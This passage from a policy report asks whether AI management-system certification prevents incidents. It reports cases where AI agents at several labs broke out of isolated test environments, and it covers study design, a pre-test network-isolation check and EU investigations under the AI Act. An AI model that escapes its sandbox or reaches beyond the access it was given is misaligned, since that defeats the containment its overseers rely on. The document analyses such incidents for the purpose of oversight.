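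Anthropic had announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, and Google Cloud had also announced one. Such certificates normally run for three years. Whether the standard failed depends first on the scope stated on each certificate. An organisation chooses which activities its management system covers, and the certifier audits only those. A certificate for a cloud business, for example, need not cover the laboratory that tests new models.

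Even if a certificate did cover the test laboratory, an accident there would show only that certification does not prevent every accident. Certification could still make accidents rarer, but comparing the four companies cannot show whether it does, because all four had an incident. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice and Meta refused, yet all four are on the list. The list omits companies that had no incident or had one and did not disclose it.

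A fair comparison would need the number of tests as well as the number of accidents. If a certified company had four break-ins in 10,000 test runs and an uncertified one had two in 1,000, the certified company would have twice as many break-ins but a fifth of the rate. Researchers would also have to allow for how dangerous the tests were and how closely each company watched its models. The best design would follow companies from before certification to some years after it, alongside similar companies that never applied. Because so few companies develop the most capable models, the study would have to include smaller firms and count near misses as well as break-ins.

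Anthropic's explanation points to one check that probably would have helped. Before each test, a script could try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and block the run if it connected. This measures the hazard directly and takes almost no effort. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company with such a script and a company with only a written policy on isolated testing could both hold the certificate.

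### Enforcement in the EU

The EU has begun to use its powers over the makers of general-purpose models, but not yet its powers over high-risk systems. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The maximum fine is the same as for breaching the high-risk duties. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

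These two investigations concern break-ins by AI agents, not failed compliance checks, and opening an investigation does not establish that a company broke the rules. They could still produce evidence that no outside study has had, because the Commission can demand internal records. Those records might show whether the companies had checks on their test environments, whether any check failed before the break-ins, and what staff did about it.

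The Commission may not get that far, because the AI Act exempts some research and testing done before a product goes on the market. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think the exemption covers tests like these. If they are right, the law does not apply to the stage when most of these accidents happened.
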